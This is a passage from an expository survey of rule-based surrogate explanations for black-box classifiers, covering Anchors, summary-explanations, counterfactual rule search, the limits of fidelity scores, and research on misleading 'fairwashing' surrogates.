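Anchors explains a decision with a clause whose conditions, when met, lead the black box to give the same answer with high probability. The method starts with an empty clause, adds conditions the original case meets, and runs the black box on random cases that satisfy each resulting clause. It keeps the most promising clauses and extends them until nearly all sampled cases get the same answer as the original. The sample can miss rare exceptions, and the final clause may contain unnecessary conditions.

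Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, require that a clause have no exceptions in a set of past decisions, because another customer's case could otherwise contradict the explanation. If a bank tells someone that it refused them credit because their credit history is shorter than ten years, and then grants credit to someone else with an equally short history, the explanation loses credibility. This method would explain Nils's refusal by listing conditions he meets, such as "estimate ≤ 72", and choosing the fewest that together rule out every accepted applicant in the records. Choosing them is a version of the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard but often manageable in practice. A further step can loosen the thresholds so that the clause covers more people.

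Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method on FICO's credit data with several models, including logistic regression and random forests. On average, a clause had 2.14 conditions and covered 1,020 people. But about 5% of the clauses covered 13 people or fewer, which is weak support for a general rule. The method needs only a record of the black box's decisions, so outsiders can use it. Rudin and Shaposhnik call the results "summary-explanations" because a clause can be true of all past decisions even if the black box doesn't use the features in it.

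*Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the same data, in which all 594 people with a risk estimate of at most 63 and an average account age of at most 48 months were predicted to default. The paper proposes allowing a fixed share of exceptions, such as 15%, so that a clause can cover more people. It also notes that a summary-explanation can be seen as the clause that a case satisfies in a global DNF. If the black box agrees with a surrogate's clause in 98% of the recorded cases the clause covers, then that clause is a summary-explanation with 2% exceptions. It is probably not the best clause for a particular applicant, but the surrogate uses the same few clauses for everyone.

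Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, set the strictest requirement. Their clauses must hold for every possible combination of the other features, whether or not it occurs in the data. They search for exceptions with a program that finds counterfactuals, which are changed versions of a case that get the opposite answer. In their example, the black box refuses a loan to a customer aged 50 with 4 accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The search proceeds as follows:

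1. Start with a candidate clause, "age ≤ 50 AND accounts ≥ 4".
2. Look for people who satisfy it but would get the loan. The program finds one with 5 accounts and an income of 900, and another with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000.
3. Add conditions that the customer meets and that exclude both of these people. "Income ≤ 500" does so by itself.
4. Repeat the search with the longer clause, and stop when the program finds no more exceptions.

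This works because, for each counterfactual, a correct clause must contain at least one condition that the counterfactual violates. Otherwise the person described by the counterfactual would satisfy the clause and still get the loan. Likewise, each of the two reasons for Olga's refusal includes at least one fact from every set of changes that would reverse the refusal.

Geng and colleagues found exceptions to about 87% of the clauses from Anchors. On census data, they found exceptions to 97.4% of the clauses they obtained with Rudin and Shaposhnik's method. These figures overstate the practical problem, because a clause fails if it has a single exception, and that exception may be a combination of features that no real person has. Neither method is guaranteed to rule out such exceptions. The comparison also favours Geng and colleagues' own method, because they used the same counterfactual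 program to build their clauses and to judge all the methods.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using black boxes that are themselves single clauses, so the correct answer is known. When the hidden clause had six conditions, their two counterfactual methods always recovered it exactly. Only 7.8% of the clauses from Anchors and 1.3% of those from the set-cover method had no exceptions. On real data with complex neural networks, even the counterfactual methods sometimes failed. For a network trained on restaurant and business reviews, 16% of one method's clauses and 23% of the other's had exceptions.

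### From single reasons to global rules

A program that can find a minimal reason for each decision may be able to combine many of these reasons into a global rule set. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, try this with classifiers for graphs. One dataset is a network of scientific papers connected by citations. The classifier predicts a paper's topic from the words in it and in papers up to two citations away.

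The classifier calculates a weighted sum for each topic, which makes minimal reasons easy to find. The program removes one occurrence of a word at a time and leaves it out if the remaining occurrences guarantee the same topic. It then replaces the individual papers with general features, such as "this word is part of the reason and occurs in a paper one citation away". It trains a decision tree on these features to predict the classifier's answers and reads the rules from the tree.

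Cavalcante and Rocha compare the result with LogicXGNN, an earlier method that also extracts rules from graph classifiers:

| Dataset | Fidelity, rules from minimal reasons | Number of rules | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The high fidelity needs qualifying because the method computes each minimal reason after running the classifier, so the features it gives to the tree already contain information about the answer. Applying the rules to a new paper would require first running the classifier and finding the minimal reason for its answer. An ordinary surrogate has a harder task because it predicts the classifier's answer from the original features alone.

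Each minimal reason guarantees the classifier's answer for its own paper, but this guarantee is also lost in the global rules, as Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge. The individual reasons are not easy to read either. Half of those for Cora contain at least 32 word occurrences, and half of those for PubMed at least 292. The global rules are much shorter, at about eight conditions each for Cora and four for PubMed, but the evidence linking them to the classifier is again a measured rate of agreement.

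## Why high agreement does not show that the reasons match

People who fit a surrogate usually hope to learn the black box's reasons from it. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives the common justification: if a surrogate matches a black box closely enough, people can interpret the surrogate instead. The argument has three premises:

1. The surrogate agrees with the black box on a sample of cases.
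2. The sample represents the cases that matter.
3. Models that agree on those cases have the same grounds for their answers.

A fidelity score tests only the agreement on the sample, and even there it leaves more open than it seems to.

### What agreement on the sample leaves open

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that close agreement is not enough. If an explanation matches the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and readers can't tell which cases those are. How much this matters depends on the reader. Staff looking for faults can measure the precision of each clause and run the black box on any case they doubt, but an applicant given one clause as the reason for a refusal can't do either.

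Rudin also argues that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original model, and the original would be unnecessary. This is true only if fidelity means agreement on every possible input. Two different models can agree on every input that actually occurs, and can easily do so when features are correlated.

*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) uses breast-cancer data to compare pairs of rules that differ in one measure of tumour size. The overlap of two rules is the number of patients who satisfy both divided by the number who satisfy at least one. Replacing "worst radius" with "worst perimeter" gave an overlap of 0.984, and replacing "radius error" with "area error" gave 1.000. If a black box used the radius, a surrogate that used the perimeter would therefore match it almost as well as one that used the radius, and a rule learner would have little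 basis for choosing between them.

Small changes in the data can then decide which rules the learner picks. Lawless and colleagues trained their method on two different samples of the same criminal records, with C = 30 both times. All four resulting clauses require a yes/no feature called "score factor". They differ in their other conditions:

| | First rule set | Second rule set |
|---|---|---|
| One clause | aged 45 or under | female |
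| Other clause | male, over 45, at least 4 prior offences, charge not a misdemeanor | male, aged 25 to 45, at least 10 prior offences |

The two rule sets performed almost equally well, but they share no clause and disagree about some individuals. If "score factor" holds for both a 30-year-old man with 5 prior offences and a 50-year-old woman, only the first rule set predicts that the man will reoffend, and only the second predicts that the woman will. Lawless and colleagues fitted these rule sets to true labels, but surrogates, which are fitted to a black box's predictions, have the same problem. Two auditors who sample different decisions by one black box could publish different explanations of it.

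The auditors could each fit rule sets to several samples and report only the clauses that keep appearing. This would remove clauses that appear by chance in one sample, but a clause about the perimeter may keep appearing because the perimeter is correlated with the radius in every sample.

### Comparing two models through their rule sets

In *What Changed?*, Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) had to deal with this instability because they wanted to use rule sets to compare black boxes. A company that retrains a model needs to know which people the new version treats differently, and overall accuracy may not reveal this. They cite a hospital readmission model. An update improved its overall accuracy but introduced errors for elderly patients, the group for whom staff had learned to trust it.

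The method fits a rule set to each black box's answers, using the algorithm of Dash and colleagues. It then pairs the clauses of the two sets to make their total similarity as high as possible. The similarity of a pair is the overlap between the cases that satisfy each clause. The final score is twice the total similarity divided by the total number of clauses in both sets, so identical rule sets score 1.

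A second version compares the wording of clauses. Two conditions score 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if only the value differs, 0.25 if they use the same variable with a different comparison, and 0 if they use different variables. For example, "age > 26 AND Master's degree" and "age < 26 AND Master's degree" score 0.625, although nobody satisfies both.

Nair and colleagues compared a random forest with a boosted ensemble, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. Both models predicted whether people in the adult census data earn more than $50,000.

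| | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the black box | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Fidelity of its rule set | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The two rule sets had an overlap similarity of only 0.44. Two of the six clauses for the boosted trees had a close counterpart in the forest's rule set, and the other four had none. If the forest's rule set contains only those two counterparts, the highest possible score was 2 × 2/8 = 0.5. In that case, the matched pairs had an average overlap of 0.88, and the low score comes mostly from the four unmatched clauses.

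Nair and colleagues take the low score as a sign that the models themselves differ. The models may well differ, since accuracies of 80% and 84% are compatible with disagreement on 4% to 36% of cases. But the forest's rule set mispredicts 19% of the forest's answers, so the forest may classify some of the four extra groups as the boosted trees do, even if its rule set doesn't show this. Running the forest on the people in those groups would show whether it does.

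To reduce accidental differences, Nair and colleagues add a penalty to the Hamming loss when they learn the second rule set:

c × n × (number of earlier clauses that the new rule set drops),

where n is the number of training cases and c is a setting. With 10,000 cases and c = 0.001, each dropped clause adds 10 to the loss, so the program drops one only if this lowers the rest of the loss by more than 10. The search for new clauses stays the same, because the program includes all the earlier clauses from the start.

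They tested the penalty by planting changes in seven datasets, which ranged from 569 to 1.3 million cases:

1. Train a black box and fit a rule set to its answers.
2. Pick one clause. Among the training cases that satisfy this clause and no other, flip each true label with a probability between 50% and 100%.
3. Retrain the black box on the altered data and fit new rule sets, with and without the penalty.
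4. Check whether the comparison identifies the chosen clause as changed.

The experiments covered logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, with values of c from 0.0001 to 0.1. The method detected the change more often when more labels had flipped, and almost always when nearly all had flipped and the penalty was low. With c = 0.1, old clauses remained even when the data no longer supported them, which is unsurprising because dropping a clause then adds 1,000 units of loss on 10,000 cases.

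Even a very low penalty made the new rule sets more similar to the old ones, probably because it is enough to decide between clauses that fit about equally well. Nair and colleagues offer no systematic way to choose c, and they note that planted changes may not resemble real ones.

The penalty makes it easier to see what has changed, but it doesn't make the original explanation more accurate. If the first rule set used the perimeter where the black box used the radius, the penalty would help keep that mistake in later rule sets.

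### When the cases change

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) point out in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can fail when correlated features are no longer correlated. Verma and Gupta's rule about people over 25 has this weakness, because it fails for a 30-year-old Texan.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes the same point about surrogates for single predictions, whose fidelity depends on the region used to test them and on how the inputs are varied to fit them. A sample of current applicants may be enough for a lender that only wants to understand decisions about them, but many of the faults that people hope to find matter most when the population changes. Lakkaraju and colleagues mention a pattern in which pneumonia patients with asthma seem unlikely to die. A model that relies on this pattern could be dangerous in a hospital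 that treats such patients differently.

Their method, ROPE, looks for a surrogate that still agrees with the black box after small changes to a few features. It minimises the average over all cases x of

max over allowed changes δ of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)),

where E is the surrogate and B the black box. For rule sets, it approximates the maximum by trying a random selection of changes. A rule counts as wrong for a case if any of these changes leads the black box to give a different answer from the rule's. Suppose the rule is "high risk if debt is above $1,000", but the black box actually looks at the number of accounts. Changing only the number of accounts can reverse the black box's answer while the debt stays the same, so the rule scores badly.

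Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted surrogates to a neural network using data from one place and tested them on data from another. They used bail records from two states, school records from two districts and health records from two counties. The table shows fidelity before and after the move:

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (two-level rule set) | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
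| LIME (several local models) | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

A single ROPE rule set lost at most 4 percentage points, compared with 15 to 18 for MUSE. But ROPE also started lower, and on the bail data it ended up only 2 points ahead. The best results came from fitting a separate rule set to each group of similar cases, which gives people more than one model to read. ROPE also protects the surrogate only against the changes the user specifies in advance.

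### The same answers on different grounds

A surrogate can wrongly suggest that a black box uses a feature. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the datasets she knows, so a surrogate could predict the model's answers fairly well from race, although the model doesn't use it. She believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history.

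A surrogate can also hide a feature that the black box uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. They also show that, in general, other features must carry nearly the same information as the hidden one. Suppose the best surrogate disagrees with the black box on 1% of cases, and the best model of any kind that leaves out race also disagrees with it on 1%. If readable surrogates can describe that second model without using race or losing fidelity, then some readable surrogate without race disagrees with the black box on at most 3% of cases.

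Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how people respond to such surrogates, using bail records of about 32,000 defendants. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should or should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students most often wanted. This classifier served as the black box, and because it was made of rules, they could also show it to people directly.

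The researchers adapted MUSE to produce misleading surrogates. They removed all candidate conditions about the features they wanted to hide and added a reward for each feature they wanted to show. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier itself or one of three surrogates, then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
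|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences were very large. They also appeared despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The fidelity scores would not have helped the students, since all three surrogates scored about the same.

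A surrogate can mislead even if no one intends to deceive. If an analyst removes race from the data before fitting a rule set, perhaps out of caution, race can't appear in the explanation.

Recent work on other kinds of surrogates supports the view that a surrogate can match a model's answers without sharing its reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the use of open language models to explain closed ones, and finds that models can agree in their predictions while weighting parts of the input differently. *Faithful to What?* (2025) finds that linear surrogates can closely match a neural network's outputs but predict the true outcome less well than the network, and in some cases less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. A surrogate that closely matches a network may therefore miss the structure that makes the network accurate.

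The simplest way to check more directly whether a black box uses a suspicious feature is to change only that feature and run the black box again. One rule in Lakkaraju and Bastani's classifier marks Black men who pay no rent as risky, so changing the recorded race of such defendants could expose its use of race. Another way is to let people request explanations that must use a given feature. When six more students could request MUSE explanations of how the classifier treated different races and genders, only one trusted the classifier.

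ROPE also helps, because it compares how the surrogate and the black box respond to changes. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on bail data with rule sets as the black boxes, so the true rules were known. ROPE's single rule set shared an average of 6.2 rules with the black box, compared with 4.4 for MUSE. CFIRE, the method of Müller and colleagues, can avoid some irrelevant features because it relies on local explanations. This works only if those explanations are right, and local explainers often disagree.

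### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

A company that fears a lawsuit could deliberately choose an explanation that makes its black box look fairer than it is. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, people complain about a black box's decisions and demand an explanation. The company then searches for a readable model that agrees with most of the decisions but treats men and women, or Black and white people, more equally than the black box does.

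Their program, LaundryML, generates many decision lists and looks for low values of

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Error is the share of disagreements with the black box, and unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of "yes" answers. Raising β puts more weight on looking fair. For random forests trained on two datasets, Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 lists for each of 12 settings. They kept those with at most half the black box's unfairness and chose the one with the highest fidelity:

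| Dataset | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the decision list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by gender) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Recidivism (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the black-box income model, but the least important in the decision list meant to explain it. Explanations for individuals were even easier to manipulate. For each of 2,634 women the income model had rejected, LaundryML found a list that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among similar people.

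A fidelity of 74.8% might make an auditor suspicious, but later work achieved higher fidelity. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) used logistic regression as the surrogate and halved the unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92% on the adult data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on recidivism and 90% on credit-card defaults. They repeated this for several types of black box and four measures of unfairness.

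A surrogate with high fidelity can still greatly understate the difference in how a black box treats two groups. Suppose a black box approves 150 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women, a difference of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that refuses 25 of those 150 men and approves 25 more women halves the difference to 10 points, yet still agrees with the black box on 95% of applicants. If the original difference is smaller, halving it takes even fewer changes. The result on the credit-card data, where the difference was at most 4 points, is therefore less impressive than the one on recidivism, where it ranged from 14 to 31 points.

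Testing the surrogate on new people mostly failed to catch the company, because the surrogate's fidelity and unfairness were about the same on cases the company had not seen. Waiting for the company to update its model didn't work reliably either. On the Adult dataset, for example, a surrogate made for a neural network had 95% fidelity to that network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other types of model.

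Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the risk by finding the least and most unfair surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range of unfairness is wide, a company has more freedom to choose a surrogate that makes its classifier look fair. The range was wider on the Adult data than on the recidivism data.

The rule-list surrogates came from FairCORELS, an algorithm designed to learn fair classifiers. A fairness constraint can improve a rule set that is used to make decisions, but it makes a surrogate misleading, because the surrogate's fairness does not help the people the black box rejects.

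The best defence is to measure unfairness directly in the black box's answers, which would show the 13-point difference in the adult data. This requires auditors to have access to the black box's real answers. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race in which companies can also manipulate the data that auditors receive, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand such manipulation as an open problem.

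### Using a readable model instead

Rudin concludes that important decisions should be made by readable models rather than by black boxes that are explained afterwards. When a rule set makes the decisions itself, its rules are the reasons for them, so nobody has to infer those reasons from its agreement with another model. Reviewers also have only one model to check for faults.

Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results and improving the data brought much larger gains. She also reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately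 as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If people enter 1% of those inputs incorrectly, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

The results of Lawless and colleagues partly support Rudin's claim. Their rule sets were more accurate than the better of two black boxes, a random forest and a support vector machine, on 3 of 16 datasets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on 12. The gap was under 3 percentage points on nine of those 12 and between 4 and 5 points on the other three. Rudin's claim also covers logistic regression, which she counts among the simpler models. Logistic regression was more accurate than both black boxes on five datasets, including the adult data, but a doctor or a loan officer may not be able to read one with hundreds of binary features.

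A readable model may be worth a loss of two points in some settings but not in others. The black box may also already be in use, and a company that sells predictions may not want to reveal a model that anyone could copy. Rudin acknowledges this commercial obstacle and sees policy as the only way around it.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) suggests a compromise in which the company keeps a readable model secret and gives each person only a part of it that explains their own decision. The paper tests whether other people who match an explanation get the same positive answer from the model. On FICO's credit data, its explanations had no exceptions, while those from LIME had a false positive rate of 19.78%. The compromise avoids the gap between surrogate and black box, but people outside the company still can't inspect the whole model.

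Journalists and regulators are the least able to avoid surrogates because, as Aïvodji and colleagues point out, building a readable model into the process requires the owner's cooperation. ProPublica, for example, could not have replaced COMPAS with three rules. For such cases, Rudin recommends calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Described this way, ProPublica's linear model could support a statement about how the scores vary with race among people of similar age and criminal history, but not the claim that COMPAS uses race to calculate them.
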